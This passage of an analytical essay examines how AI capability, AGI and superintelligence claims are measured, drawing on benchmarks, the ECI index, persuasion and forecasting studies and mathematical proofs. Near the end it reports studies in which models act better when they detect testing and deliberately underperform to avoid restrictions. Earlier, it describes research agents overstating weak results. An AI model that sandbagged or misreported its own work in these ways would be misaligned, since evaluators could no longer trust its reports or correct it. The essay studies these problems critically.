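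Part of this argument, that no dataset contains everything, applies to every test, including useful ones. A driving test covers a few streets on one afternoon, but the examiner still learns something about how the person would drive on other streets. A small sample can support a claim about a large pool if someone has chosen it well, so the complaint about how researchers choose tasks is the stronger one. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and they set AGI aside to concentrate on claims about general vision or language. The choice of tasks matters more for AGI because the pool of possible tasks is far larger.

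Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how the makers of language-model benchmarks choose and justify their tasks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered 21 questions about each.

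| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Draws at least some tasks at random from a defined pool | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Takes all its tasks from readily available data | 12.3% |
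| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the top row is less reassuring than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions concern qualities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. The low figure for statistics matters because readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck without an estimate of uncertainty.

Bean and colleagues also show how a good exam for people can mislead when a model takes it. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

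The review has limits. Two reviewers who independently read a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, so it omits most of the benchmarks in the launch announcements of 2026. A benchmark can also measure the right thing even if its makers never wrote down why. Still, the figures make it risky to assume that a test called "reasoning" measures reasoning.

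### One number from many benchmarks

Combining many benchmarks should help, since the peculiarities of one partly cancel those of another. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different exams.

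The model behind the index predicts the score of an AI model $m$ on a benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- $C_m$ is the model's ability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

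A computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits the known scores. This works even if two models were never scored on the same benchmark, provided that enough other models link the benchmarks. The original study covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the values needed to predict a model's score on a benchmark. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. GPT-5 has an ability of 150, which is 4.6 above the difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.08 gives 0.368, which the formula converts to a predicted score of 59%. ARC-AGI, the benchmark of coloured grids, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so GPT-5's predicted score is 72%.

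| Ability (ECI) | Predicted score on WeirdML | Predicted score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 84% | 99% |
| 173 (highest in late 2026) | 90% | nearly 100% |

ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, separates models well near its own difficulty but hardly at all above it. Models with abilities of 166 and 173 differ by about one point on ARC-AGI, compared with six on WeirdML. The index can still rank new models after a benchmark saturates because it uses scores from harder ones.

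There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues' ability estimates reflect more than skill at these 38 tests. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. METR's tasks are mostly software, though, so this supports a claim about fairly broad technical ability but provides little evidence about ability in negotiation or nursing.

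The index is most useful for ranking models and tracking how fast they improve. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the second-highest score of 148 models when Anthropic released it in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* now lists the model 61st of 240, although its abilities have not changed.

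Small differences in rank mean less. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with a range from 142.6 to 147.3. The ranges overlap, so o3 was probably but not certainly ahead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives these ranges a better statistical basis and allows direct comparisons between models.

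### Why the index has no point marked "AGI"

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore had to choose a scale, and it did so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* says that values on their own are meaningless and that the scale has no maximum. A claim that AGI begins at 180 would be a stipulation about an arbitrary scale.

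People are also missing from the data. Researchers could add a group of, say, forty pharmacists as another test-taker, and the fit would then give the group an ability score. They could use it to compare a model with the pharmacists on the benchmarks in the set, but not on anything those benchmarks leave out. That limit matters because superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains.

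A single number also doesn't show a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that used the general index to choose a model for writing software would have picked the weaker one. Ho and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier data, in which the second-largest source of variation, after general ability, was a mix of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that an Epoch researcher named "Claudiness".

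The choice of benchmarks also affects the ranking. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the method gives its content twice the weight, although the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. An index averages over benchmarks, so its result depends on who divided the questions among them. Developers can also train for the popular benchmarks, which would inflate the index along with the scores.

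### Test results and real work

The best check on any of these numbers is to give the models work to do. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) partly does this. It tests AI agents on 108 tasks, each an entire office workflow that the agent must complete on a real computer using several programs. The tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, whereas those in earlier computer-use benchmarks were mostly short and narrow.

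Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If a workflow has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, without noticing its mistakes, it completes the whole workflow correctly only 36% of the time. An agent can therefore score high on single steps and still often fail at the whole job.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines two ways of scoring OSWorld 2.0. Partial accuracy averages the credit earned on each task, and binary accuracy counts only perfect results. If an agent prepares 108 expense reports and gets one in ten entries wrong in each, its partial accuracy is 90% and its binary accuracy is zero. Which figure matters depends on how easily someone can find the errors. An announcement that gives only "accuracy on OSWorld 2.0" could mean either.

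Published runs also use different tools. The official baselines mostly click and type as a person would, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* also lets the agent run commands directly. In that setup, the same language model does the tasks, plays the user who answers the agent's questions, and runs inside the evaluator. Any judgement the evaluator leaves to the model could therefore be biased towards the model's own way of doing the tasks.

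#### A test of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work with no answer key. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper on each question, with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who had submitted the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. The agents couldn't look up the findings, because nobody had published them, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

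The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both of their papers failed, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both agents stopped before spending half of the model budget, even though no AI reviewer had accepted their drafts in dozens of rounds.

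Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. No human team attempted the questions in six days, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have succeeded in that time. To check whether the setup explained the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and nearly every failure appeared again.

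They contrast this with tasks where a program can measure success. For example, agents have beaten expert humans at speeding up the training of a small language model, because they can try something, check the score and try again. Researchers have no such score for whether a question is dull or an approach is hopeless. Most benchmarks need automatic scoring, so a collection of benchmarks will tend to contain the kind of task that agents are best at.

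#### Newer models and the people who use them

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the ECI, an index Epoch publishes. A model can fall short of that standard and still do much of the work well. These results are from the summer of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

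Judgement still seems to be a weak point. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, describes teams using the model on difficult scientific problems. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But the card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also tended to overrate their results.

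Studies of software developers measure how AI affects people's productivity, not what AI can do alone. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

That trial used the tools of early 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The two figures measure different things in different workplaces, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. A factor of 1.9 would still be a very large effect, but it describes people and AI working together and doesn't show that AI could do the research alone.

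### Does AGI already exist?

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The four academics work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics.

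They begin by assuming that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees. So a definition of AGI should not demand more of a machine than of a person. It can't require superintelligence, for example, because no human would qualify. They also consider many features of human thought inessential.

On evidence, they reject the idea of one decisive test. People judge each other's intelligence from many signs, and Chen and colleagues propose doing the same with machines. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where three of them work, lists their three tiers:

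- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

They think the leading language models have reached the expert tier. They open with a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, a much better result than the chatbot Eugene Goostman's.

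In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence. He argues that people who define general intelligence by benchmarks leave out the generality that the term originally stood for and mistake ever better approximations of intelligence for the real thing.

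Marcus is right that benchmark scores don't entail general capability, but Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't require them to. Teachers conclude that a student understands a subject when that explains her exam results better than anything else does, even though the results don't entail it. The dispute is about what else could explain a model's results. When a person solves PhD-level physics problems, we can safely assume that she can also plan a week's work and notice when an approach has failed, because these abilities usually go together in people. Kirgis and colleagues found an agent with expert engineering skills but poor research judgement. The same inference may therefore be unreliable for models, however impressive each score is.

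The two sides also use different definitions. Chen and colleagues allow a general intelligence to have serious gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, use a ten-domain definition that excludes any system completely unable to store long-term memories. The two sides could therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Finding a disagreement about the facts requires asking both sides for a prediction, such as whether a current model could run a small shop for a year without help.

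Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" describes the evidence well, since the models are excellent at some things and poor at others. But the claim that a model is "jagged AGI" is hard to test unless its supporters set a limit on the gaps, because otherwise they can treat any new failure as consistent with the label.

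### What would refute a general claim?

How much one failure matters depends on the claim.

| Claim: better than the best people in ... | Effect of one clear failure | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| every domain | refutes it | success in every domain |
| virtually all domains | none, unless failures exceed the number allowed | success in all but a stated few |
| most domains | none by itself | success in more than half |
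| some domains | none | success in one or two |

Noam Brown of OpenAI made a modest claim in November 2026 when he wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Mowshowitz quotes him in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and also complains that the model often can't work out what its user wanted. That weakness isn't evidence against Brown's claim, which covers only some domains, but it would count heavily against a claim about every domain.

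Success is harder to generalise from than failure. Suppose testers pick 20 of 100 domains at random, and the system beats the best people in all 20. If it were worse than them in one of the 100, the testers would have had an 80% chance of missing that domain. Even 12 failures among the 80 untested domains would be compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. The result strongly supports the claim that the system beats the best people in most domains. It gives some support to the claim that it does so in "virtually all" domains, if that allows a dozen exceptions, and almost none to the claim that it does so in every domain.

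This calculation overstates what real benchmarks can show, because it assumes a random choice from a complete list. Nobody has such a list, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew any tasks at random. If testers favour domains with automatic scoring, 20 successes are little evidence about performance in domains without it.

How the list divides work into domains can also decide the outcome. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents failed at AI research if it counts as one domain, but if engineering, choosing questions and judging evidence count separately, they passed engineering and failed the other two. Someone who wanted to say "most domains" could split engineering into ten and leave judgement as one. Evaluators therefore have to choose the domains before they see the results.

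To refute a claim, a critic should also be able to repeat the failure on a task the claim covers, using a current model and making a serious attempt to get its best performance. A screenshot of a chatbot's silly answer isn't enough. By this standard, the repetition with GPT-5.6 Sol made the research result considerably stronger.

Critics also have a duty to say what would satisfy them, because a position that no result could disprove is no more scientific than a label that fits every system. Chen and colleagues object to sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure on something slightly harder.

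Critics can legitimately change the test, however, if they can explain why the old one measured the wrong thing and whether the new one avoids that fault. A success can show that a task needed less intelligence than people thought. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor sign of general ability. ARC Prize did better than most by stating the limits of ARC-AGI-3 before any model had come close to saturating it. It has also published its definition of AGI, so opponents can check whether it later changes its standard.

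Promoters can change the test just as easily, by switching to a weaker definition when a model fails under the stronger one. Both sides could prevent this by stating in advance what result would change their minds. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Before seeing the grades, someone who believes AGI exists and someone who doesn't could each write down how many accepted papers out of ten it would take.

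## Measuring performance above human level

A claim of superintelligence is a claim to outperform the best people, which most tests can't reliably measure because people write the questions and the answer key. Suppose expert pharmacists write a 100-question exam and make four mistakes in the key. A system that answers every question correctly scores 96, while one that makes the same four mistakes scores 100. Harder questions help only while the experts can still answer them. The leading models already do too well on METR's longest tasks and Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 for the results to distinguish them.

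People can often recognise a result they could not have produced. A weak chess player can still see who is in checkmate. To measure ability above human level, testers must judge results by something other than an expert's answer key, such as a win over an opponent, a later event or a proof that a computer can check.

### Contests and Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how many points the first will score against the second, where a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point:

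$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

- $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of players A and B.
- $E_A$ is the score A can expect per game.

If a program is rated 3,250 and the best human 2,850, the program's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−400/400)), or about 0.91, so it should score about 91 points in 100 games. A gap of 200 rating points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. After each game, each player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 10, the program gains 0.9 rating points for beating the human and loses 9.1 for losing.

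The Elo scale has no maximum, unlike an exam. Once a program wins every game against people, those games show only that the gap is large, but testers can measure further by playing programs against each other. If one program is rated about 400 points above the best human and a second program scores 91% against it, the second is rated about 800 points above the best human. The rating gap measures how far a machine surpasses people, which Bostrom's "much smarter" leaves unspecified.

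Early matches between people and machines were closer than their fame suggests. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by 3.5 to 2.5. That score corresponds to a gap of only about 58 Elo points, which is too small to measure in six games. In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by 4 to 1 in 2016. The next year, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 to 0. After results like these, nobody seriously disputes that the best programs play both games better than any person.

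A rating describes results against a player's usual opponents. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses. "Superhuman at Go" therefore means that a program beats professionals who play normally, though some people may still be able to beat it.

Some leaderboards use similar mathematics to rate chatbots, with users voting for the better of two answers. This again limits the measurement to what humans can judge. If the voters can't tell which of two legal arguments is sound, the rating measures which one they liked.

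### Persuasion

A contest can also measure a social skill if the researchers record its effect on other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured persuasion this way, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They released the study in June and later added a follow-up survey.

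In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software assigned them at random to a person or an AI without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to that group.

| Human persuaders | Shift towards the policy, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
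|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their shift rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points in that experiment.

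The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage therefore looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than his quality superintelligence, but it is still a real advantage because a campaign using AI has no reason to slow it down.

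In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

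The results for individual persuaders may be the most relevant to a claim about the best people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the highest was 4 points below the AI's average. This supports the claim that AI beat these experts at changing strangers' minds in text conversations. It doesn't extend to speech, to friends and doctors whom people already trust, or to experienced negotiators and politicians, neither of which was tested as a group.

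### Forecasting

Forecasting can test an AI on questions that no expert can answer with confidence, because events eventually supply the answers. On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website. Other AIs finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Entrants scored more points the closer their forecasts were to the eventual answer and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang of Texas estimates that he built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, and he spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

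Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post, says that each cup has only about fifty questions and involves a good deal of luck. In the previous cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third. If a tenth of the entrants were AIs and everyone were equally skilled, an AI would win one cup in ten, but AIs would take three or more of the top five places less than 1% of the time. The AIs' other two top-five places are therefore better evidence than the win. However, bots built on the same few language models may do well or badly together, which makes it more likely that AIs would take several top places by chance.

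In a separate comparison in July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports this result and compares recent tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup to exhibition matches. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions extend only about four months ahead.

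AI also had more trouble with conditional questions, such as how cutting police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts still considered them worse than the top human forecasters in November 2026. Policy-makers usually need conditional forecasts, but only half of each forecast can be checked. If a city cuts its police budget, nobody can observe the crime rate it would have had otherwise.

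Forecasting also has a ceiling, set by how predictable events are rather than by people. The best possible forecast that a fair coin will land heads is 50%, even for a superintelligence. If the best human forecasters were already close to the limit of how well next month's oil price can be predicted, a vastly more capable system would beat them only slightly.

### Problems that nobody had solved

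Unsolved mathematical problems have no answer key that a developer could leak or an expert could get wrong. Specialists can take months to check a proof, but if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can verify that every step follows from earlier ones.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. All 68 were open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access, at most $300 of model use and at most 72 hours of working time. It scores on a conjecture only if it writes a proof or disproof in Lean that passes an automatic check.

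Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in extra attempts, many of which had larger budgets. The extra attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved two of the five problems on every attempt but solved two others only once in three attempts, so a single attempt can easily miss a problem that a model can solve.

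By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month. The count includes solutions from any source at any cost, so it is not a model's score.

The requirement to use Lean may lead to underestimates of what models can do, because a model might find the right argument but run out of money while translating it. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős conjecture in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

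A set of open problems also favours the AI, because it includes only problems that people have failed to solve. Suppose that people can solve 900 of 1,000 problems, and an AI can solve 500, including 10 of the 100 that people cannot. On those 100 the AI scores 10 and people score 0, although people are far ahead overall. Solving an open problem shows that a system did something nobody had done before, but it doesn't show that the system is better than people at mathematics in general.

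#### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 problems or groups of related results, in fields ranging from the theory of computation to geometry. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

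OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model attempted. Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more than others.

| Status on 10 October | Share of the 372 | What people still had to check |
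|---|---|---|
| complete Lean proof | 42%, about 156 | whether the Lean statement matches the original problem |
| no complete Lean proof | 58%, about 216 | the argument itself |

OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that one (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the collection's error rate is unknown because nobody could have reviewed hundreds of research papers so quickly. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings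 (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

The first row of the table is much stronger evidence than the second, but it is incomplete. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally restricted the Lean version to even numbers below 1,000, Lean could accept a valid proof and the conjecture would still be open. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the originals.

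A mismatch had already turned up in another OpenAI result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

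Later verification has been uneven. Epoch counts many of the Erdős problems in the October release as solved and links to OpenAI's Lean proofs, which gives that part of the collection some outside support. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. Until others can read the proof, the announcement is weak evidence of what the model can do.

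Even if only the results with complete Lean proofs hold up, a single model will have solved a large number of open problems across many fields in a short time. No individual mathematician works that fast across so many fields. This is good evidence of superhuman performance in part of mathematics, but the model failed to produce a publishable result on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted.

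### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

When no proof or outcome is available, testers can check whether a system's answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments. For example, they found that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records changed over time in impossible directions. Suppose a model predicts a men's 100-metre record of 9.50 seconds in 2030 and 9.55 in 2035. A tester can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without knowing how fast anyone will run, because a record can't get slower unless officials cancel it.

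The method gives a minimum number of errors. If 20 of 100 such pairs contradict each other, at least 20 of the 200 forecasts are wrong, so the error rate is at least 10%. The true rate could be far higher, because a model that predicts 8 seconds for every year is consistent but almost certainly wrong every time.

Consistency checks can therefore disprove a claim that a system is reliable, but they can't show whether it is superhuman. Fluri and colleagues found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent boards, even though chess engines beat all human players. People also contradict themselves, so a fair comparison would give them the same pairs of questions.

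### Where nothing settles the result

Much of what people call intelligence produces no winner, proof or timely outcome. A government that reforms its pension system may wait forty years for the results, and it can't rerun those years under a rival plan. If two advisers disagree about whether a doctor should tell a dying patient everything, events won't show which of them was right. If a dispute ends after a manager steps in, the manager may have judged the people well, or they may have been about to make up anyway.

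Asking people to judge the answers doesn't solve the problem. In the persuasion study, the share of false claims a persuader made barely correlated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. If judges rated advice on pensions in a similar conversation, a system could win by making more claims rather than giving better advice. Expert judges with time to check would do better than these participants, but only on points they can check.

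Failed tests are also hard to interpret, because more attempts and money can turn a failure into a success, as they did for Astra on three of the Erdős problems.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that leading models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation. Experiments have shown that models can tell test conversations from real ones better than chance, and that some behave better when they believe they are being tested. In other experiments, models deliberately gave wrong answers after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on them. These findings come mostly from artificial scenarios and don't show how often models change their behaviour in ordinary testing.

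The effect of evaluation awareness depends on what the test measures. A model can hide an ability by answering badly, but it can't fake a valid proof or a series of wins at chess, so evaluation awareness mostly weakens conclusions that a system can't do something. In a test of ethical or social judgement, a model that recognises the test can give the answers testers are likely to want and then act differently in use, so a good result is less trustworthy than one in mathematics.

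### Which claims can the evidence support?

Present methods can establish that a system is superhuman at a named task if the claim also states the opponents and the conditions. For example, a large experiment supports the claim that a system changes strangers' minds in text conversations more than champion debaters do. The claim that the system is "superhuman at persuasion" is broader, because it also covers courtrooms, sales meetings and arguments between friends.

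Contests, proofs and later outcomes can't establish that a system is superhuman in virtually all domains. A system that won every comparison they could settle might still do badly in the remaining domains. Developers often train models on tasks that a computer can score, so training may have helped least in the domains that are hardest to test.

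## How companies define and declare capability levels

No test can show that a system is superhuman in virtually all domains, so any announcement of superintelligence rests partly on judgement, usually that of someone at the company that built the system. Readers can better judge the announcement if they know what the company gains from it and whether anyone outside the company can check the claim.

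### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early investor, are the clearest example, because for several years commercial rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans or how much work counts as "most". OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI presented this arrangement as protecting its mission from commercial pressure. The arrangement also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would free its best technology from the licence, and gave Microsoft a reason to object.

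In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure ability. If competitors sold equally good systems for almost nothing, a system that could do every office job might never qualify. A narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements might earn enough to do so. The definition suited Microsoft because OpenAI was losing money, so a declaration was a long way off.

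Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but didn't name the panel's members or publish the definition they would use. The new terms also made a declaration matter less, since Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but had to stay below a limit on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration.

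In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Two months later they removed the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end in 2030. Neither date depends on AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian news report, adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

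| Terms | Meaning of AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early agreements | the Charter's definition | OpenAI's board | whether Microsoft's licence covered new technology |
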